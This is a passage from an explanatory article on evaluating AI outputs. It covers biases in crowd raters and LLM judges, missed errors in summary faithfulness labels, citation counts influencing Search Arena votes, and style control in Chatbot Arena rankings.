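Crowd and expert ratings differ on other tasks too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd raters gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy, and the median kappa between the two groups was 0.33. Selecting crowd raters by self-reported skill may not close such gaps. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked participants how many people "they" referred to. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time and other crowd workers 69.0%, compared with 80.8%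 for local students who were not native speakers. The researchers suspect that the recruitment site's "English language" expertise category did not make clear that they wanted linguists.

### Studies in which people resisted surface cues

Two studies from 2026 found that people paid little attention to surface cues that strongly affected LLM judges. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added markers to answers without otherwise changing the wording. Some markers were statements that most earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, that its claims lacked a source, that an extremist had provided it or that no human had reviewed it. For each of four types of marker, three graduate students in computer science compared 250 marked answers with the originals. They rated factual consistency, logical coherence, completeness and overall quality on a scale from 1 (the marked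 answer is much worse) through 3 (equivalent) to 5 (much better). The average ratings for all four qualities and all four marker types fell between 2.96 and 3.04.

Xu and colleagues used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test could not show that the markers had no effect. A study that is too small will also fail to find a difference. They chose in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, 0.30 points, and then tested whether the data could rule out a true average of 2.70 or lower and one of 3.30 or higher. The data ruled out both for every average, with p-values below one in ten million, so each average must lie within 0.30 points of equivalent.

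The margin is generous, because 0.2 points were enough to put the wrong system ahead in the earlier worked example. The observed averages are more reassuring than the test result, since all were within 0.04 points of 3.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points on a ten-point scale when answers carried unfavourable markers of the same four types. Across all the unfavourable cues in the study, the seven models tested lowered their scores by an average of between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3 14B). However, the students compared each marked answer with its original and could see that the text was the same, while the models scored each answer alone. A person who saw only the marked answer might also lower the score after reading that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful.

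Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested formatting. Each pair contained the same content once as plain prose and once with Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold text. On 30 pairs, Soumik and a volunteer chose the version they would rather read and use. One picked the formatted version 63% of the time and the other 50%, for an average of 57%. On the same pairs, four of the five LLM judges chose it far more often:

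| Judge | Chose formatted version | Chose plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |

The table understates Llama's preference for the formatted version because Llama called many ties. When it picked a side, it chose that version about 22 times out of 23. GPT-4o chose it 16 times out of 28, or 57%, the same rate as the two people.

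The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 44% to 70%, so the result is consistent with both no preference for formatting and a substantial one. A true preference of 57% would correspond to about 49 Elo points, which could reorder a close ranking. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik excluded a third volunteer who had chosen "Response 1" every time. Because the formatted version appeared on a random side, that volunteer's choices split 14 to 16 between the two versions and would have added noise but not a bias towards formatting.

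Neither study provides much evidence about crowds. The raters were few and closely connected to the researchers, and Xu and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, so they had less reason to hurry than people paid by the task. The tests were also easier in that both versions had the same content, so there was no factual error to overlook, whereas Wu and Aji's crowd had to weigh length against truth. A rater who ignores bold text when two answers make the same claims may still miss a false claim in a well-presented answer.

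### Replacing people with LLM judges

The case for LLM judges is strongest when the alternative is a hurried crowd. Wu and Aji's LLM judges penalised factual errors according to their severity, and GPT-4 ranked accuracy even better when asked about it separately. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd raters assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 for agreement with the crowd's average, while individual raters scored 0.32 for agreement with the average of the others. But a model can match the crowd's average because it shares the crowd's biases. More usefully, the researchers inspected cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, and tended to side with o3.

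Agreement among LLM judges has the same weakness. GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51 with each other, but only 0.09 and 0.14 with Wu and Aji's experts. Both models penalised bad grammar more than major factual errors, so using both would have made the ranking look better supported without removing that bias. The experts agreed with the crowd about as little as with the models, with a kappa of 0.08.

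The way researchers count ties can also make LLM judges appear to agree with people more often. Wu and Aji note that an earlier study's figure of about 80% agreement between LLMs and crowd raters left out ties and inconsistent verdicts. With those included, agreement was about 60%. Later models may still avoid ties. In a sample of 400 comparisons used by Soumik, people called a tie in 24%, while four of the five LLM judges did so in 3% or 4%. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, matched the human rate.

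LLM judges' agreement with people also varies by task. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an LLM judge with the average of three human raters and found a correlation of 0.58 for image generation, but only 0.16 for a task in which participants invented acronyms. The low correlation on the acronym task may be weak evidence about the judge's quality, because the human raters had to decide how funny the acronyms were.

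Switching to LLM judges can also introduce biases that people lack. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which LLM judges, but not people, marked down expressions of uncertainty. These biases differ between models and change over time. GPT-4 and Claude-1 favoured whichever answer came first, but Soumik found almost no such preference in five models tested in 2025. When one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts, Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter. All five usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete.

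Developers therefore need to test the model they plan to use. They can use pairs with identical content to detect a preference for formatting or position, and pairs with planted errors to check whether the judge prioritizes factual accuracy. Such tests are cheap. Soumik's best-performing setup, which showed Gemini 2.5 Flash each pair in both orders, cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Instructions can reduce some biases but may not remove them. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step cut the margin by which it favored formatted over plain answers from 68 to 49 percentage points.

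## One false sentence in a mostly correct summary

Wu and Aji's raters compared whole answers, many with several planted errors. Many real outputs are harder to judge because they contain a single false statement among correct ones. Researchers call a summary faithful if its source document supports everything in it, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether raters apply this rule. They suspected that raters instead pass a summary when most of its sentences are right, a tendency they called Averaging Bias.

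A rater's rule for passing an output can change the results greatly. Suppose each output makes ten independent claims, and each claim has a 97% chance of being right. All ten are right in 74% of outputs (0.97^10), so 26% contain an error. A rater who accepts one wrong claim in ten would still pass 96.5% of outputs, and a rater who only requires most claims to be right would fail about five in a million. If the accuracy of each claim rose to 99%, the share of outputs with an error would fall from 26% to 10%, but the pass rate under the "most claims" rule would hardly change.

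Real errors often cluster in the same outputs, which lowers the 26% figure. If 97% of claims are right, the share of outputs with an error could be as low as 3%, if every claim in each faulty output is wrong, or as high as 30%, if each faulty output has only one error.

### How the test works

The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used have one label for each summary and none for individual sentences, so they used five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as LLM judges. Each judge read the source document and one sentence at a time, and scored the sentence 1 if the document supported it and 0 if not.

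The researchers combined these labels by taking either their minimum or their mean. The minimum follows the strict rule, because a single 0 makes the result 0. The mean gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one false sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. They calculated how well each result correlated with the human labels across a benchmark. If raters are strict and the judge makes no mistakes, the minimum matches the human label every time and the mean does not. If the mean correlates at least as well as the minimum, the raters were probably not strict.

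This reasoning fails if the judge makes too many mistakes, because mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean. A poor judge could therefore make strict raters look lenient. For example, a judge that mislabels 10% of sentences has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of correctly labeling all eight sentences in a fully supported summary. The minimum would wrongly fail that summary 57% of the time, while the mean would drop only from 1 to 0.9 on average.

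Zhang and colleagues calculated the error rate at which a strict rater's labels would correlate equally with both results. The test is valid only below that rate, which was 17.5% of sentences for the benchmark AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the benchmarks DiverSumm and HaluEval, they found no such limit below 50%, the error rate of guessing.

To estimate the judges' real error rates, the researchers labelled every sentence in 25 random summaries from each benchmark. The judges were wrong on 12% to 16% of sentences in AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% in AggreFact-Other. The paper states that the 95% confidence intervals also lie below the limits. But the intervals in its appendix extend above the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three of the five on AggreFact-Other.

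The limits also depend on the sentences in a summary being right or wrong independently of each other. In the opposite case, where every summary is wholly right or wholly wrong, strict and lenient raters would give identical labels. The mean would still correlate better than the minimum, because it averages the judge's labels, which would be repeated measurements of the same thing. With two-sentence summaries, half of the summaries right, and a judge that errs 20% of the time, the correlations would be 0.73 for the mean and 0.63 for the minimum.

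### Results on the four benchmarks

Each cell gives the correlation with the benchmark's labels for the minimum, followed by the mean.

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
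| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean did better for all five judges, as the hypothesis predicts. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, it did better for only three of the five, and the gaps on AggreFact-CNN were no larger than about 0.02 in either direction. When the researchers replaced the 0s and 1s with the judges' probabilities, those counts changed to four judges on AggreFact-CNN and two on DiverSumm.

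The mixed results also do not show that raters were strict. Zhang and colleagues simulated raters who sometimes passed a summary if at least half its sentences were faithful. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher when 60% of the labels followed this lenient rule, even with a perfect judge. On DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal when 40% of the labels followed it.

### Where the labels came from

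The HaluEval result is not evidence about raters, because no rater judged the summaries. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took news articles with existing summaries, treated those summaries as correct and had ChatGPT write a plausible but false version of each. Their human labellers marked only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT answers to general queries. Zhang and colleagues explain this in their appendix, but their main text counts HaluEval among the benchmarks with human labels. HaluEval supplied 20,000 of their 22,224 examples and their clearest statistical result.

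The mean could do better than the minimum on HaluEval because some of the original news summaries are labeled correct even though they end with links or teasers for other articles. If a judge correctly flags such a line, the minimum fails the whole summary, while the mean deducts only part of the score.

AggreFact-Other has a different problem. Most of its texts are claims or answers to questions, and the software that split them into sentences often produced fragments. In the sample of 25 texts, the researchers could not judge 33 of the 61 "sentences". The remaining 28 amount to about one per text, so a rater usually had nothing to average. If a judge marks a fragment as unsupported, the minimum drops to 0 even when the one real claim is right. Zhang and colleagues also tried an absurd rule that passes a text if any sentence in it is supported. On AggreFact-Other, this rule correlated better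 with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges, which suggests that the fragments caused the minimum's poor results.

That leaves the two benchmarks with mixed results, and many of their labels did not come from overall verdicts. For 618 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, raters marked particular errors and the label came from those marks. For 293 of the 563 in DiverSumm, the labels came from judgements of individual sentences. If raters did not flag a false sentence in these cases, they had probably missed it or thought it was supported.

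Better evidence comes from a further test that used human labels for single sentences, 4,903 from one dataset and 5,367 from another. A language model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the same judges labelled the claims. The mean correlated better with the human labels in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. However, Zhang and colleagues report no error limit for this test, so the judges' mistakes could still explain the gap.

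### Errors that passed

A manual audit gives more direct evidence that faulty summaries receive good labels. The researchers called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but all five judges had flagged at least one of its sentences as unsupported. They then checked the sentences that all five had flagged.

| Benchmark | Share of passed summaries that were suspicious | Summaries reviewed | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
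|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 25 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 25 | 24 of 27 |

Excluding HaluEval, the audit confirmed 37 of 51 sentences. Some were plainly false, such as the claim that Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said that the manager was six games away from the title. Others were harmless leftovers that a sensible rater would ignore, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Three of the four DiverSumm examples that the paper lists are leftovers like this.

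The audit can't show how often raters accept errors, because it left out any sentence that even one judge had accepted. The reviewer was also not fully blind. The review page hid the judges' labels, but its questions covered only flagged sentences, so the reviewer could tell that the judges had objected to them.

A rater who passes a summary with a false sentence may have missed the error rather than averaged it against the correct sentences. Suppose a strict rater notices each false sentence 60% of the time and rejects any summary in which they notice one. A summary with one false sentence would pass 40% of the time, and a summary with three would pass 6% of the time. The pass rate falls gradually as errors accumulate, much as it would if the rater gave partial credit. A halo effect could lead raters to miss more errors, because they would read a generally good summary less critically.

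Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing raters the errors they had let through and asking whether they had noticed them. Clearer instructions might solve the problem if the raters had noticed the errors, but raters who had missed them would need more time or a better way of checking.

### What sentence-by-sentence labelling gains and costs

Raters can instead label each sentence or claim, and researchers can calculate the overall label from those. This keeps raters from averaging the parts themselves, and they also tend to agree more. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared scores for whole summaries with clause-by-clause labels on the same 120 summaries. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for summaries of science fiction stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical papers. Part of the drop is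 arithmetic, since an average of many yes/no labels varies less than a single score. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

To save work, Krishna and colleagues tried labelling a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of the summaries was close to the one from labelling every clause, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, they scored each summary by its share of supported clauses. The shortcut works badly under the strict rule, because checking half of the clauses in a summary with one false clause misses it half the time.

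Raters can still miss errors when they read more closely. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. When raters gave one verdict per summary, a group from Mechanical Turk passed 97%, a group from the freelance site Upwork passed 64%, and the authors passed 45%. Three Upwork freelancers then labelled every sentence. Their agreement was very high (kappa of 0.85), compared with 0.27 for the authors' first verdicts on whole summaries.

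Yet the sentence labels caught only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries that the researchers eventually identified. The researchers found the other 25 by adding their own verdicts, agreed on through discussion, and those of freelancers who checked possible errors suggested by GPT-4. These freelancers caught 50 of the 60 but also marked 15 of the 36 sound summaries as faulty, because some of GPT-4's suggestions were wrong but convincing.

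These figures also suggest that most of the errors got through because raters overlooked them, rather than because they averaged them with the correct sentences. The Upwork raters passed 64% of summaries when they judged them whole, and sentence-by-sentence labelling produced a pass rate of 63.5%. If averaging had been the main problem, labelling each sentence separately should have lowered the rate. The comparison is imperfect because the number of raters and the voting rules differed, and a sentence counted as false only if two of the three raters marked it.

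Checking a summary against its source is slow, though not always expensive. Subbiah and colleagues paid each freelancer $100 to label all 96 summaries, so three raters cost about $3 per summary. Their own review took about ten hours. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) found that raters spent most of their time looking for evidence in the source, so it introduced a tool that highlights relevant passages. Krishna and colleagues found highlighting useful only when a summary was mostly correct or copied its source closely.

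Splitting a text can also remove the context that a sentence needs. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. They used a language model to screen out such statements and discarded about 42% of their initial examples. Other claims remain ambiguous even in context. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement between raters fell to 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement, for claims that at least one rater was unsure about. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others from reasonable differences in interpretation.

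Even with perfect labels, the strict rule favours short summaries. If each claim is right 97% of the time, a summary with twenty claims has a 46% chance of containing an error, compared with 26% for one with ten. Evaluators can avoid rewarding brevity by reporting both the share of supported claims and the share of summaries with any false claim.

### Ranking automatic fact-checkers

Developers use automatic fact-checkers to screen more text than people can read, and often choose between them by their agreement with human labels. If raters pass mostly correct summaries, a checker that rightly rejects those summaries gets a lower agreement score. On AggreFact-Other, combining Qwen3-4B's sentence labels by their mean instead of their minimum raised its correlation with the human labels from 0.07 to 0.18 without correcting any sentence label. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose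 the mean, which is the more lenient rule.

Errors that raters miss can also make an automated checker look as good as an expert. Subbiah and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-4 checked each claim in a summary. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. The method scored 67% and the authors 69% when measured against the freelancers' sentence labels, but 65% and 86% against the fuller set of labels. Part of the authors' gain came from the inclusion of their own verdicts in the fuller set.

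Human labels can also be too harsh. Seo and colleagues re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and judged 6.7% of the labels wrong and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models. In the AggreFact-CNN part, examples labelled supported rose from 47 to 62 and those labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, the opposite of what Averaging Bias would produce. But the sample started with equal numbers of each, so it probably contained more summaries wrongly labelled unsupported than a random sample would.

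Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, found that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong in samples from four datasets. Correcting them raised language models' measured performance by up to 15%. But in both studies, people rechecked only examples on which language models had disagreed with the original label. If the models had made the same mistake as the original raters, the wrong label stayed and the models still got credit for matching it. To estimate how many such errors remain, researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of the labels that the models had agreed with.

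## Citations that raters count but do not open

A summary usually has one source document, so a rater knows where to check it. An AI system that searches the web may cite six pages in one answer. A rater can count those citations in a second or two but has to open all six pages to check the answer.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) found that voters on a public website preferred answers with more citations. Citing irrelevant pages was about as strongly associated with winning votes as citing pages that supported the answer. These data can't show whether the citations themselves attracted the votes. Experiments that add citations to an otherwise unchanged text give better evidence on that, and other studies have recorded how rarely people open the links.

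### Votes on answers from AI search systems

Search Arena opened in March 2025 as a tab on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare language models. A user asks any question, two anonymous systems answer it, and the user can vote for one of them or call a tie. In seven weeks, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The search systems came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI. Only 19.3% of the requests were for a specific fact, and the rest were for things like analysis, recommendations or explanations.

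The researchers treat a vote as a personal preference, not as proof that the winning answer was correct. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons to test whether users were voting at random. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers related votes to citations with a Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses and can also estimate how much a feature of the answer shifts the odds. The number of citations had a statistically significant coefficient of 0.209. A one-unit lead in citations on the model's normalised scale therefore multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^0.209 = 1.23, which raises an even chance of winning to 55%. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

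The association with citations was strongest for requests for analysis. It was not significant for practical guidance such as debugging, perhaps because users can test that kind of answer themselves.

### Supporting and irrelevant citations

Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the cited pages supported the claims. They sampled about 100 conversations for each of eight types of request and downloaded over 20,000 web pages for 780 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, split the answers into claims and paired each claim with the page cited for it. It then labelled the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels.

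Voters favored answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.285), and they favored answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect. If most voters had opened the links, irrelevant citations should have earned an answer much less credit than supporting ones.

The two estimates are less precise than they look. The paper shows their uncertainty only on a chart, without giving the limits as numbers. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 780 votes gives each coefficient a standard error of roughly 0.07, or a 95% interval of about 0.14 on either side. The 0.01 difference between the two estimates would then have a margin of error of about 0.2. Voters could therefore value supporting citations considerably more than irrelevant ones without this sample showing it.

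Labelling mistakes would also pull the two coefficients together, because some supporting citations would end up in the irrelevant group and vice versa. Longer answers have more claims to attach citations to, so they tend to have more citations of every kind. The researchers describe adding the three citation counts to this regression but do not mention length, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

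### An audit of four search engines in 2023

In an early audit of AI search, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that answers can seem useful while citing sources badly. They put 1,450 queries to each of four systems. Raters scored how helpful and informative each answer was, then opened the cited pages. In the table, citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support.

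| System | Perceived usefulness (1–5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

The correlation between usefulness and precision was −0.96, but it is based on only four pairs of averages, one for each system. If the two were unrelated, four systems would still show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The usefulness scores also differed by less than 0.3 points.

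The audit also doesn't show that raters reward citations. YouChat had the highest usefulness score even though citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the inverse correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness. Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased the pages it cited, which made its citations accurate but sometimes left the question unanswered. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which raters had good reason to find less useful.

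### How often people open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found from browsing data that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary of search results. Unlike raters, these people were searching for information, and nobody had asked them to judge the summary.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students a task closer to a rater's. They asked the students to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning the references. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but they left most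 links unopened even though they were explicitly told to judge accuracy.

This probably happens because raters treat a claim that could be checked as if someone had already checked it. A citation is often a fair sign of care from a human author, who risks being caught inventing sources. It is a weaker sign from a language model, which, as Warren and colleagues note, may misrepresent a source or cite one that does not exist. A rater who does not open the link cannot tell whether the source exists or supports the claim, and each additional citation makes the answer look better supported.

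### Whether answers with more citations are simply better

Answers with more citations may also win votes because they are better answers. A system that searches more widely can cite more pages and cover the question more fully. Search Arena provides some support for this. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more web content, compared with 57.6% at the medium setting, although the same change made no significant difference for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

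Searching can also improve an answer when voters see no citations. Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the general Chatbot Arena, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search on factual questions (p = 0.012). The version with search tended to give more exact dates and figures, which may be a real merit or another surface cue.

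Two other results suggest that better answers only partly explain why voters prefer responses with more citations. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena, the site's operator, controlled for length, citation count and the kinds of website cited. Length and citation count both remained significant, so voters did not prefer responses with more citations just because they were longer. Accuracy on simple facts also does not explain the votes well. Ten of the search systems answered between 89% and 93% of a sample of 500 short factual questions correctly, yet their win rates ranged from 29% to 67%. But such questions don't measure how fully a system covers a broad topic, and Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage and factual accuracy may rise with the number of citations.

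Experiments can isolate the effect of citations by adding them without changing the text. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults. Some participants saw AI-written answers with reference links, and others saw the same answers without them. The links increased trust about as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was significant for three of the nine questions, including one on inflation, but not for others, such as those on vaccines and gun control.

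In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 crowd workers ask ChatGPT ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. For some participants the citations linked to relevant pages, and for others to pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. Average trust on a ten-point scale was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

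Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. On its own, their regression gives this only weak support. Citations added 0.39 points to trust, but this effect was 0.27 points smaller when they were random, leaving a gain of 0.13 that could easily be chance. Participants could identify a random citation only by hovering over the number to see the web address, which they did for only 9.8% of the cited answers. Otherwise, random and relevant citations looked identical. Most of the 0.27-point difference is therefore probably due to chance differences between the people in the two groups, and random citations may raise trust almost as much as relevant ones.

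Ding and colleagues found no significant difference between one citation and five, which seems to contradict Search Arena, where the number of citations mattered. The studies' designs may explain the discrepancy. Each of Ding and colleagues' participants saw the same number of citations throughout, whereas Search Arena's voters saw two answers side by side, which makes a difference in number easy to notice.

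These experiments measured trust in single answers, so they do not settle why answers with more citations win votes. A test on Search Arena could. For each pair of answers with irrelevant citations, the site could remove those citations from one randomly chosen answer and leave its wording alone. Choosing at random would balance the quality of the edited and unedited answers, and the removal could only make the citations more accurate. If the edited answers won less than half the time, voters would be rewarding irrelevant citations. About 800 votes, not counting ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%. The site already displays citations in a randomly chosen format, partly to hide which company made each system, so random edits would not be a large change.

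### Making raters open the sources

Liu and colleagues' audit shows how to get raters to open links. Raters had to judge every citation and paste in any sentences from the page that supported it, which is hard to do without opening the page. Only people who had passed a trial task with feedback could take part. They spent about four minutes on each answer with citations and earned $1 for it. When three raters judged the same answers, each pair agreed more than 82% of the time. At that price, checking both answers for all 12,652 Search Arena votes would cost about $25,000, and probably more because many of those conversations had several turns.

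The audit can't show whether opening the sources changes a rater's score, because raters scored usefulness before they opened anything. Having them score the answer again afterwards would measure any change. The first score is still useful for learning how an answer strikes someone who doesn't check the sources.

When participants in Ding and colleagues' study hovered over an answer's random citations, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant web address may have cancelled the trust that the citation would have added. But participants chose which citations to inspect, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. A fair test would randomly assign people to inspect the sources or not.

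Making the evidence easier to access might achieve some of the same effect at a lower cost. Warren and colleagues cite research in which showing evidence from sources directly on the page, for example through dropdown buttons, led people to engage more with those sources while judging whether a claim was true.

Even a rater who opens every link checks only whether the page supports the claim. Liu and colleagues stress that this is different from checking whether the claim is true. An answer that repeats an error from the page it cites would get full marks for its citations, so a rater judging factual accuracy also needs to check other sources.

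## Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena votes

In Search Arena, an answer's length was more strongly associated with winning votes than its number of citations. Length also matters on Chatbot Arena, the general site that Search Arena belongs to. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started the site, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* This correction estimates how much votes depend on length and formatting and removes that part from each model's score. It moved one model by 12 places. People disagree about whether it made the ranking more accurate, because longer answers often contain more of what the user needed.

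### From votes to ratings

As on Search Arena, users vote on two anonymous answers to each request. They can also mark both answers as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes in total.

A raw win rate would depend on which opponents a model happened to meet. The Bradley–Terry model, which Miroyan and colleagues also used, avoids this by predicting every vote from the difference between two models' strengths:

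chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. It gives 50% for two equal models, 73% for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2. Arena estimates all the strengths together with a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. Unlike the Elo ratings in Wu and Aji's study, these estimates do not depend on the order of the votes.

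The predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so the scale needs a chosen reference point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published in July 2025, fixes an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and places the others relative to it. A strength difference of 1 equals 400 / ln(10), or about 174 points, on the Elo scale.

### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds four terms to the difference in strength, for length, headers, bold text and lists:

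chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + length weight × length difference + header weight × header difference + …)

Each difference is relative to the total for both answers. For length, which LMSYS counts in tokens (words or pieces of words), the formula is:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The researchers then normalise the differences so that the four weights are comparable. Their post doesn't define this step, but it usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so that each weight gives the effect of one standard deviation. They estimated the weights with all four features in the regression and with only some of them:

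| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting and one answer is a standard deviation longer, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. On the rating scale, that is an advantage of 0.249 × 174, or about 43 points. Formatting has much less effect. An answer that led by a standard deviation in lists, headers and bold text together would gain about 13 points, enough for 52% of the votes.

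The weights for formatting are larger when the regression leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then includes some of the effect of length. The weight for length could likewise include the effects of cues that are missing from all of these regressions, such as an assertive tone.

Style control lowers the score of a model that usually writes more than its opponents. If two models split their contests evenly, ordinary Bradley–Terry gives them the same score, even if one always writes answers a standard deviation longer. Style control attributes some of that model's wins to length and places it 43 points below the other.

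### How far models moved in 2024

The models in the first style-controlled ranking are now obsolete, but their changes in rank show how much the choice of method could matter.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
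| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the regression controlled for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept its rank because controlling for length raised it and controlling for formatting lowered it again, which suggests that its answers were fairly short but heavily formatted.

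Models moved so far in the rankings partly because their scores were close. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, so a modest deduction could drop a model below many others. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) reports that only 50 points separated the first model from the tenth in Arena data from around the same time. A style advantage of 43 points would cover most of that gap.

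### A second estimate of the value of length

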